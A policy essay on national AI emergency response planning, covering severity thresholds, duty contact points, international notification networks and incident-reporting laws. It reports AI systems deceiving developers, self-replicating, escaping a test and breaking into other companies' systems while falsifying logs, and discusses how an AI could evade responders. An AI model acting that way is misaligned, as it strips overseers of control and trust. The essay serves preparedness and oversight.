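# Designing a national AI emergency response plan: contact points, emergency powers and incident management

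## What counts as an AI emergency, and how severe it is

A national AI emergency response plan sets out in advance whom to tell, who decides, what the law allows and how to keep essential services running when an AI system causes, or may be causing, a fast-moving crisis. Governments that write one first have to decide what counts as an emergency. They can define it by actual or imminent harm, by loss of control, or by whether the event overwhelms the people who normally handle such events. Loss of control means that an AI system is acting outside anyone's control, regardless of what it has done so far. Laws and proposals already include wording for each test, and an event can easily meet one without meeting the other two.

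### Three thresholds

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and report the gravest dangers, has the clearest harm test. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property losses. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

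A great advantage of this approach is that anyone can check a casualty count, but the count is only available after people have been harmed. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", a narrower term, and three of its four kinds also require harm. Theft of a model's weights (the stored parameters that make up the model) and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The kind that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

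In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI incidents against eight escalation criteria of their own. They concluded that waiting for harm before escalating is a mistake when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. For example, a developer may know that somebody has copied its model but not what the copy is doing. As a precedent, they cite the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. They also note that a breach affecting 10,000 people and causing documented psychological harm would fall below California's thresholds. The EU's resilience rules for finance set lower thresholds on several dimensions, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours' duration and €100,000 in losses. The loss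 threshold would be far too low for a national emergency, but measuring severity along several dimensions is a sound idea.

An incident can count as loss of control even if nobody is harmed, but definitions of loss of control vary widely in breadth. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) sets out the wording of a US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill's definition covers a system that behaves contrary to human instruction, operates beyond its intended scope, or subverts oversight or shutdown, among other things. Read literally, it includes a coding assistant that edits the wrong file. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the much narrower definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires that systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control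 is either extremely costly or impossible". This excludes a system that engineers can stop in an afternoon.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) provides one set of terms for both minor and catastrophic loss of control. It draws 12 concrete scenarios from a review of 130 works and sorts them into three bands by severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it starts. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. An emergency plan is mostly for the middle band, since deviations belong in an incident log and nobody would be left to carry out a plan after extinction.

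American cyber policy is the closest existing model for a test based on capacity. The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), a presidential directive usually called PPD-41, separates "significant" cyber incidents from the rest, and the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, explains the difference. The affected organisation resolves the vast majority of incidents alone or with "routine levels of support". Agencies keep enhanced procedures, with dedicated leadership and staff, for significant incidents that exceed their standing capacity. This test needs no theory of AI, and it measures response capacity, which a plan exists to change. However, under this test a thinly staffed country has more emergencies, and emergencies are identified late when events move faster than the responders.

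A usable definition combines the harm test and the capacity test. An AI emergency is an event that threatens severe harm, exceeds routine response, and has AI as a known or credibly suspected material cause. Because the definition requires only a threat of severe harm, officials can act before anyone dies. Loss of control over an AI system is strong evidence that severe harm may follow, so it works as a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that raises the level of response.

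### When AI is only a suspect

The words "credibly suspected" matter in that definition because a plan that required proof of an AI cause could not start until the investigation ended. In the first hours of a crisis, responders can see that a service has stopped working, but the evidence about why is in the logs of a software supplier or an AI developer. An AI system that deceives its operators may also have tampered with that evidence.

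Gomez and colleagues use causation as their first criterion, as a filter, and grade it by confidence. But they found cases in which a single interaction could not show whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Their examples were sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, where the pattern was visible only across many users.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. Suppose a step causes a loss L if the alarm is false and a net benefit B if it is true. The step is worth taking when the probability that the alarm is true is above L/(B + L). The loss from waking a duty officer and phoning a developer might be a thousandth of the benefit of an early start, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that the alarm is true justifies the call. Disconnecting a cloud region that hospitals depend on might do as much harm in a false alarm as it prevents in a real one,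 so the alarm would have to be more likely true than false. Gruetzemacher considers the extreme case, an emergency shutdown of power and production, which could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. He wants such a shutdown to require extremely high confidence and approval from the highest political authority, and he mostly rules out automatic triggers because of the harm a false positive would do. He concedes that such confidence may not come quickly.

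The formula makes frequent alarms look slightly better than they are because it treats each one as independent. In practice, people respond more slowly after repeated false alarms, so C gradually rises. Still, some steps are so much more disruptive than others that a single standard of proof makes no sense. Suspicion should be enough to convene people, preserve logs and ask questions, but withdrawing a service from the public should require much stronger evidence.

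### How a severity scale works

A severity scale applies that principle by sorting incidents into levels, each with a person in charge and a set of actions. The US cyber incident severity schema has six levels, from 0 to 5. According to CISA, it is meant to give every department the same view of how severe an incident is, how urgent the response is, how senior the coordinating officials should be and how much to invest in the response.

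CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023) describe six severity levels. Level 5, "Emergency", is for an imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of the national government or American lives. Level 4, "Severe", is for a likely and significant impact on interests such as public health and national security. At level 3 a demonstrable impact is likely, at level 2 an impact is possible, and at level 1 it is unlikely. Level 0 covers inconsequential or unsubstantiated events, so an unverified report of an escaped AI agent would start there. Incidents at level 3 or above are "significant", and the federal government may form a group of its agencies and affected companies to respond to them. Three federal cyber centres agree on the rating.

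*Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019) objects that PPD-41 came with no standard method for ranking incidents, which leaves officials to improvise a judgement for each major incident. CISA's scoring system partly fills this gap by calculating a score from the observed activity, the type of actor, the dependencies between sectors and the potential impact. To apply it to AI incidents, somebody would have to decide what "actor" means when no person directed the attack.

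The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Annexes* compare the levels for cyber incidents with the activation levels for natural disasters, which are numbered in the opposite direction. Cyber level 5 corresponds to disaster level 1, an event that no level of government has the capabilities to handle. To avoid confusion, an AI plan that involves both cyber and disaster responders should name its levels in words.

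Gruetzemacher classifies incidents by the response they merit. A Class 0 incident merits no serious restriction of critical infrastructure, and responders disrupt at most a single data centre. A Class 1 incident merits such restrictions: shutting cloud regions, cutting networks, disabling autonomous robots. A Class 2 incident merits a widespread emergency shutdown, including power. Across these classes, he also distinguishes adversarial events, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones, in which humans lose control through speed, complexity or dependence.

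The second distinction, between accidental and adversarial events, is the more original contribution because it changes the kind of response. Accidental events call for circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions that people install beforehand and can reset quickly, like the rules that halt share trading in a crash. They stop the problem by breaking the coupling between the systems. Adversarial events call for deliberate escalation because an adversary adapts. More senior officials authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. If they lift the measures too early, the system may restart from a hidden copy.

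Gruetzemacher's scheme is hard to use in the first hours because responders must know whether an event is adversarial before choosing a response, and he leaves detection and verification out of his scope. His lowest class, Class 0, also seems to conflict with his own definition. It includes events that a developer can trivially stop without help, where regaining control would hardly be "extremely costly". A plan could borrow the distinction between circuit-breakers and escalation without the classes.

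### Warning signs before an incident

Severity scales rate an event only after somebody has noticed it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) raised the separate problem of noticing for the US government by listing loss of control among the time-sensitive threats to national security. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, goes further by naming deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a system making working copies of itself) as warning signs that researchers have already found in advanced models. It also reports that experts have no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or on which signs are best to watch.

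On their account, detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Models may behave differently under test than in use. Anyone can download the weights of an open model and change it with hardly any oversight. The response to a warning sign is also unsettled, because companies' published safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a risk, and there is no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

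Most of the steps they recommend would lay the groundwork for such a threshold. They say governments and developers should agree on a shared definition and criteria for detection. Developers should write escalation protocols and practise them regularly. Governments should consider mandatory reporting, and should give developers' employees disclosure channels and protect those who use them. Developers, national AI safety institutes and departments should coordinate across sectors and borders.

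The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has since proposed a set of levels. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues track seven indicators, including scheming, unauthorised acquisition of resources and gradual drift in a model's behaviour, and grade the overall picture from 0 to 5. At level 1 the signs appear only in research or controlled tests, at level 2 in isolated incidents in real use, and at level 3 in consistent patterns across deployments. Level 4 means widespread incidents and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. The scale tracks the general level of danger rather than signalling that an emergency is under way. A country could stay at level 2 for a year with no emergency, and the right response would be to staff the duty desk properly.

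It is not obvious whether behaviour that begins in a controlled test and ends in another company's live systems belongs to level 1 or level 2. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that it had found and contained an autonomous agent inside its infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* counts the episode, which involved OpenAI's models, as an indication of loss of control.

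### Four cases on one scale

The table applies the US cyber schema, alongside the three thresholds, to four cases. The levels are judgements, and reasonable officials could differ by one level.

| Case | Cyber schema level | Harm (California's wording) | Loss of control | Exceeds routine response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments outage, AI suspected | 3, or 4 if it lasts | Probably not | Unknown at first | Yes |
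| Agents leave a test, little damage | 1 | No | Yes on the Senate bill's wording, no on the Safety Report's | No |
| Misuse of an open-weight model | 3 to 5, depending on the target | Depends on the model and the act | No | Usually |
| Slow build-up of small failures | 0 or 1 each, 3 together | No, there is no single incident | Disputed | Only late |

In the first case, the payments outage, cards stop working across a country at midday, and engineers suspect an AI agent that a payment processor uses to install software changes. The economic damage puts the event at level 3 almost at once, whether or not AI is involved. The outage probably doesn't meet the State of California's test, because an ordinary malfunction is not on its list of conduct. Only the capacity test gives a quick answer. Because engineers suspect the agent, responders also have to suspend its permissions, call its developer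 and find out who else runs the same one.

The escaped agents are the hardest case for any scale based on harm. Two organisations have to clean up but nobody dies, so the event rates a 1. Gomez and colleagues would treat loss of developer control as a reason to escalate immediately, although one of their test incidents, strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent, rated only an "alert". Gruetzemacher calls a system that lacks the ability to resist containment a "nuisance rogue". If the system is highly capable, has just got free and still depends on computers that people can identify, responders are in a "self-exfiltration window", a brief period in which stopping it is comparatively easy. These two situations can look identical on the first day, so it is hard to know how far to escalate. The sensible rule is to rate the damage at 1 and hold the response at alert until the developer can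 show that every copy has stopped.

Misuse of an open-weight model, by contrast, can cause terrible harm without any loss of control. If a criminal gang runs a published model on its own hardware to attack hospitals, the model is doing what its users want. The State of California's definition covers cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it may not even cover this attack, which the gang is directing. Expert-level help with a biological weapon would count, provided the model is large enough to be a frontier model and the information was not already public. The hospital attack does not clearly fit either of Gruetzemacher's two types. The cyber schema works well here because it rates the effects on the hospitals.

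Suspected weapons plots are harder to classify. Gomez and colleagues make chemical and biological assistance an immediate trigger, yet they discarded an alleged ricin plot. Under their rules, the plot must have either failed the filters for causation and scope or passed them but triggered none of the later gates. A national plan should require at least a phone call in both cases.

Some AI emergencies build up slowly from failures that don't deserve attention individually. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues cite this as a "standing condition", a continuing harm with no start or end. They propose grouping incidents that share a root cause and rating the group, as EU finance rules already require banks to do. Their own results show that this rating is difficult.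 They report that the psychological-harm and deepfake cases escalated at a gate that requires severity level 4, but also that neither case reached level 4 in any one category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, and a scale that rates each category separately cannot combine those scores.

Their remedy for standing conditions is to trigger a response when those conditions change. Banks expect some fraud every day and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance; a regulator could likewise escalate when the rate, severity or distribution of AI harm shifts abnormally. This requires common categories, and the figures OpenAI and Anthropic currently publish cover overlapping but different things. Gruetzemacher describes a slow case called "slow capture", in which institutions come to depend on AI over years and lose the skill to manage without it. He classes it as an accidental event, for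 which the remedy is a circuit-breaker, but it is hard to say what would trip one when the change is always gradual.

### AI in national risk registers

Planners use risk registers to decide which of these cases to prepare for. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials divide risks into acute and chronic. Acute risks are discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks weaken the economy, security or way of life over many years. The guide classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

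Whether a risk is classed as acute or chronic affects how officials plan for it. For each acute risk, they write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version excluding very unlikely extremes. They then estimate its likelihood and score its impact from 1 to 5. A hospital manager, for example, can plan against such a scenario. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) uses a different method for the 26 chronic risks it covers, so AI itself has no such scenario. However, the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks make it worse. For cyberattacks, for instance, they must consider AI that automates attacks.

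The 2026 edition also has a new entry for "digital resilience failure", based on the global IT outage of July 2024, and the payments case would fit there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives its likelihood as 1% to over 25% and its impact as moderate to catastrophic, ranges too wide to be much help in judging severity. Severity terms also differ between jurisdictions. The UK rates a cyberattack on data centres as "moderate", with up to 200 deaths, which is four times California's casualty threshold for a catastrophe.

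Whether loss of control should have its own entry in the register was raised in Parliament in February 2026. Answering for the Cabinet Office, Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the register treats AI as a chronic risk and that loss-of-control scenarios are in a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because the government prepares for consequences that many risks share. A hospital without power needs the same generator whether a storm or a software agent cut the supply.

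But the generator is the easy part, because escaped agents would also require decisions that no flood plan covers, such as which developer to call and whether to believe its assurance that everything has stopped. The chronic label fits a slow build-up of small failures better than an escape that begins on a particular day. Ministers could fix this by keeping AI among the chronic risks and adding one acute scenario, based on material already in the science department's register.

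## What a 24-hour AI emergency contact point does

An emergency contact point is the office that receives the report that the agents have escaped and then makes the call to the developer. Anyone with urgent news of an AI emergency can reach it at any hour, and it can start the government's response.

Suppose an engineer at a cloud company phones at 02:40 on a Sunday to report that AI agents are opening accounts with stolen credentials. The agents seem to come from a developer in another country. The duty officer records what the engineer has seen and when, which systems are involved, and what the company has already done. The officer then confirms the caller's identity by ringing back on the number that the company has lodged with the government. Next, the officer judges how urgent the report is, using a short list of questions that specialists wrote beforehand. If the answers meet a trigger,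 the officer alerts the lead agency (the body that directs the response) and connects the engineer to its on-call official. The officer then finds the people at the developer who can stop the agents, and contacts at other cloud companies that may be hosting the same agents. Finally, once the lead agency agrees, the officer notifies the governments of the other countries involved.

The tasks come in this order because mistakes tend to do more harm at each step. Most officials will forgive one pointless call in the night, but a government can't easily take back a statement to a neighbouring country that one of its own companies has lost control of an AI system. But following the order strictly would be slow. If the company's switchboard is closed, confirming the engineer's identity might take an hour, so the officer should start alerting people in the meantime and tell them the report is unconfirmed.

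### Forms, technical teams and hotlines

Most governments already have something that looks similar, in the reporting forms that regulators use to build up a record of incidents. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, has proposed a voluntary hub of this kind, through which the federal government would collect, analyse and share data on AI incidents. The hub could reveal a pattern across hundreds of small events, and it would still work if nobody read the reports over a weekend. Companies often have days to file a report.

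A cyber response team is closer to what is needed. These teams help organisations find and remove intruders from their computer systems, many of them take calls at night, and they could handle the engineer's call well. But their callers are usually organisations that have been hacked, so they may not know who at an AI developer can halt a training run, or whom to wake at the health ministry if a medical chatbot starts recommending dangerous doses to thousands of people.

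A leaders' hotline has the opposite limitation. The people it connects can make almost any decision, but someone must first tell them that one is needed.

### Four networks that already exist

Governments have built at least four international networks of contacts for urgent events, and their rules differ a good deal.

| Network | Binding? | Time limit | The contact's main job |
|---|---|---|---|
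| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, Article 35 | Yes | No figure; assistance must be "immediate" | Help foreign investigators, especially to preserve data |
| International Health Regulations | Yes | 24 hours to notify, once officials have assessed the event | Exchange urgent messages with the World Health Organization |
| 1986 nuclear early notification convention | Yes | "Forthwith" | Issue and receive notices of accidents |
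| UN directory of cyber contacts | No | None that binds | Put diplomats and technical staff in touch |

The cybercrime contacts have the most demanding job. Article 35, reproduced in the Council of Europe's *The 24/7 Network established under the Convention on Cybercrime*, requires each country to keep a contact available at all hours to assist with investigations. The contact's work includes giving technical advice and legal information, preserving data, collecting evidence and locating suspects. The contact must be able to communicate quickly with its counterparts abroad and with its own country's authorities for extradition and legal assistance, and each country must provide trained and equipped staff. Eurojust's *24/7 points of contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2024) describes the network as the only one whose members have a legal duty to provide 24-hour capability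 for cybercrime and electronic evidence.

Article 35 lets a country choose whether its contact point will carry out the measures itself, if domestic law allows, or merely "facilitate" them by finding someone else with the power to act. That person will probably be hard to reach at night. A country setting up an AI contact point faces the same choice for every task on its list, and should write down what it decides for each.

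The network's secretariat tests it by messaging the contacts and timing their replies. In February 2024, 24 countries answered within 15 minutes, 38 within an hour, 62 within 24 hours and all 68 within 30 hours, according to the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2024).

That may be good enough for preserving records in a fraud case, but it would be poor in an AI emergency. If an incident involves three countries picked at random from the 68, the chance that all three answer within an hour is (38 × 37 × 36)/(68 × 67 × 66), or about 17%. The chance that all three answer within 15 minutes is 4%. Countries with large AI industries may well be quicker than average, but the published totals don't show whether they are. The test is also easy to pass, because a reply shows only that somebody read the message, not what that person could do next.

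The same test produced new contact details for ten countries, including Sweden, France and Brazil. Such directories go out of date all the time. By November 2025 the network had grown to 81 countries and the secretariat had circulated 12 updated versions of the directory, according to the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025).

The health network has a better method for judging urgency. Under the International Health Regulations, each country has a national focal point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at all times. The focal point sends urgent messages to WHO and gathers information from hospitals, border posts and other departments. Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify WHO if it might become an international emergency. They consider whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual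 or unexpected, whether it might spread across borders, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, they must notify WHO.

The record of national focal points under the International Health Regulations is mixed, mainly because a focal point can pass on only the information its government lets it have. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China to verify reports of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The regulations allow 24 hours for a first reply, and China provided information on 3 January. A WHO review committee concluded in 2021 that many focal points lacked the authority or resources to do their job. Amendments adopted in 2024 require each country to have a national authority that coordinates how it applies the regulations, which suggests that designating a contact point had not been enough.

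The nuclear convention was a response to the Chernobyl accident. Workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl two days after the explosion, before the Soviet Union had announced anything. Governments agreed the convention within five months. It requires a country to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that may send significant radiation across a border, including its nature, time and exact location, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Contacts must be available continuously. In the IAEA's working arrangements, a "national warning point" receives messages around the clock and a "competent authority" verifies them and replies. An AI plan could use the same division directly, since it lets a country have one person on duty overnight without keeping its experts on duty too.

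A binding duty to report and a working phone line don't guarantee that a government will be candid or give enough detail. During the Fukushima accident in 2011, the head of the IAEA publicly asked Japan for more timely and detailed information and then flew to Tokyo. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no government has acknowledged that its country was the source. Getting full and candid reports is likely to be harder with AI incidents, because the evidence that an agent came from a particular developer may exist only in that developer's logs, while radiation that crosses a border can be measured by anyone there.

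The UN directory, which opened in May 2024, has the loosest rules of the four. States may nominate a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both, and more than 100 have done so. The UN sends periodic test messages, but contacts are not required to respond, and there is little public evidence of how the directory performs in a serious incident. Pairing diplomatic and technical contacts is still worth copying, because a technical team can explain what an AI system did but usually has no authority to tell another government that the act was unintended.

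### A specification

Staffing one post around the clock takes about six people. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes 4.5 people working 37.5 hours each, and the rest cover leave, sickness and training. Few governments would pay six AI specialists to wait for a call that may come twice a year, and good specialists wouldn't stay. The sensible arrangement is to have a generalist on duty at all times and a specialist on call who must answer within 15 minutes.

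The generalist needs questions as simple as the health ones. For AI, they might ask whether the system is still acting, whether it has reached more than one organisation, whether severe harm is plausible within a day, and whether the developer can't stop it or can't be found. If two answers are "yes", or two are "nobody knows", the generalist would wake the specialist. This would produce false alarms, but each would wake only one person.

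Every on-call post also needs deputies. Suppose each of three people answers 80% of calls, and the officer tries the next person after five minutes without an answer. If they miss calls independently, somebody answers 99.2% of the time. That assumption fails if they are all at the same conference or all use the same mobile network, so the rota should keep at least one of them in another place and on another network.

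The experience of the health focal points suggests that authority matters more than equipment. The duty officer should have written permission to bring the lead agency, the specialists and the affected companies onto a call without asking anyone first. The officer should have no power beyond that, and someone more senior should decide whether to switch off a service.

For each frontier developer, large cloud provider and model-hosting site, the contact point needs direct numbers for someone who can suspend accounts or stop a run, and for a deputy in another time zone. A press office or sales line is no use. The direct numbers are hard to get, and companies' own commitments won't supply them. As of November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) listed no public information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents,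 or on any commitment to notify governments when a model crosses a red line. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have an agreement to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities, but it is unclear how they use it. Governments will probably have to request or require the numbers, then call them unannounced every few months to check that the right person answers.

The victim and the developer may be different companies, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the contact list has to include firms that don't see themselves as AI risks.

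A caller with a cloned voice could impersonate a developer's head of security and start a false emergency, or impersonate the government and persuade a cloud company to cut off a hospital. Calling back on a number already on file defeats most such attempts, provided that nobody can change the number by email. For requests that would interrupt a service, a second official should confirm through a different channel. The contact point should still take reports from callers it can't identify, since the person with the most to report may be an employee who is afraid to give a name. If an identity check fails, the officer should record the report but limit what they disclose and what they ask others to do.

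This suggests a public number for incoming reports and a private directory of everyone the officer may need to call. According to the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (June 2025), the cybercrime network already keeps its directory in a members' area of an online platform, which all its contacts had joined by spring 2025.

An online directory is useless when the internet is down. The contact point should keep a printed copy, satellite phones, access to priority calling on the public telephone network, and a place where named people go if they can't reach anyone for, say, an hour. None of this is expensive. It is harder to ensure that the AI system under investigation can't read or alter the messages about it. A system with access to the responders' plans or messages could use them to evade or manipulate the responders. SecurityBrief reported this argument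 from CYGNVS, which has an obvious interest in making it because it sells a separate communications platform for incidents, but the argument is sound. During the Hugging Face break-in, the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A response team would be taking a needless risk if it coordinated in an office chat tool with a built-in AI assistant.

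### Where to put it

The institution that hosts a contact point shapes what it does. Of the 81 countries in the cybercrime network, 68 have a contact in the police, 19 in the prosecution service and only three in a cybersecurity body (some have more than one). This arrangement suits a network used mainly to preserve evidence, but it would work badly for an AI emergency, which may not involve a crime.

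A national cyber agency is the easiest place to set up the contact point, because it probably already has a night desk, secure lines, foreign counterparts and working relations with cloud companies. But its staff are used to looking for human attackers, so they may mistake a runaway AI agent for an ordinary intrusion and lose hours looking for the person behind it. They also have less to offer when the harm is medical or psychological.

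An AI safety or security institute would understand the report better. Its researchers test frontier models and know the people who build them, so they could tell within minutes whether the engineer's story is plausible. But these institutes are research bodies and work office hours. Many also rely on developers' goodwill for access to models, so it would be awkward for them to call a developer at night and ask whether it has lost control of one.

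An emergency management centre already has a room, a rota and a standing arrangement with ministers, and it is used to waking people in every department, but it can't judge a technical claim. California has chosen this kind of host and has developers report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services.

In most large countries, the emergency centre is the best body to take the first call, with specialists from the AI institute on call and the cyber agency joining by default. Each handover loses time and detail, however, and a report that passes through three bodies may arrive garbled. Keeping the original caller on the line while the specialist joins removes most of this problem. A small country with only one competent night desk should use it, whichever body runs it.

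### Who has named one

As of December 2026, no government appears to have publicly named an office with all of these tasks. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a duty desk can operate without an announcement, and cyber agencies would certainly take such a call today. But a contact point is of limited use if an engineer in another country can't find it.

In May 2026 South Korea's National Security Office met with several ministries and set up a joint team of technical experts to share information on vulnerabilities and coordinate rapid responses to AI-driven cyber threats, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *South Korean Government Launches Joint Response Team for AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026). In July the country's internet security agency published a manual on responding to threats that involve large language models, according to Digital Policy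 Alert's *Internet and Security Agency issued AI security threat response manual* (2026). Both the team and the manual deal with security, so they might not cover a malfunction with no attacker.

In February 2026, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute were still urging UK ministers to develop a crisis response strategy specific to AI (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). They were concerned about AI-generated falsehoods after events such as terrorist attacks, which the duty officer might also receive calls about.

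### The US-China incident channel

The most prominent new arrangement is between the United States and China, which distrust each other. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council confirmed the channel in nearly the same words but kept the term AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The two governments also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November.

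Some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other. *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* (Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters) reported that ideas discussed before the summit included warnings about rogue AI systems anywhere in the world and notice that an autonomous system had done something that could look like an attack. A Chinese scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* raised the same concern, that one side could mistake a malfunction in the other's system for a deliberate attack.

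Experts disagree about the threshold for a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on cases of grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. If the agents in July had broken into a Chinese company, a call would have been required under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's. The lower threshold looks better for this purpose because a warning is most useful before the other side has drawn its own conclusion. But it would also mean frequent calls, some of them embarrassing, and each government would be tempted to stop making them.

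Triolo added that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel would need dedicated technical staff. He is surely right on the first point, since Washington can't warn Beijing about an escape it doesn't know about.

The government receiving a warning may not believe it, because a government that had launched an attack would have every reason to call it an accident. To be credible, a warning would have to include details the other side can check, such as the addresses the agents are using and when the developer will cut them off. Those details may also reveal how an American or Chinese laboratory works, and Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

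By late November, few details of the channel were public. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as something the two sides "had agreed to establish". A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human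 control of military SI* found no mention of that agreement in any written statement from the talks.

An earlier US-China channel on AI failed for reasons that a better design could avoid. It began with a dialogue between officials in Geneva in May 2024 and did not outlast the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The delegations were also mismatched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that the United States sent technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. A link between two permanent duty desks, each with a diplomat and an engineer on call, would be less exposed to elections and would connect people who do the same job.

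## How quickly governments learn of AI incidents

Governments mostly learn of AI incidents from the companies that built the systems, and in 2026 they often learned late. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. If the law had required OpenAI to report the incident within 72 hours of discovering it, the government would have known 7 to 37 days sooner, depending on when in August OpenAI found out, but still more than six weeks after the event.

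The delay before a government learns of an AI incident has up to three parts. Detection is the time until somebody notices that something has happened, attribution is the time until somebody works out which AI system caused it, and notification is the time until the government is told. Lawmakers set reporting deadlines that run from discovery or later, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. These deadlines shorten notification but do almost nothing to speed up detection or attribution.

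### What the laws require

Three US states and the EU have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. As of December 2026, only the California and EU laws are in force.

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Deadline and when it starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | 15 days from discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
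| New York RAISE Act | No, starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from having reason to believe that an incident occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes | "Without undue delay" in the act; 2 to 15 days in the code, from learning of the model's involvement | European AI Office |

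On 10 November, New York opened a portal where large developers must register before its law takes effect, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's law takes effect on the same date as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In New York, every frontier developer must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register and publish a safety framework, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains.

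All three states also require a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York, the developer must still make the 72-hour report as well.

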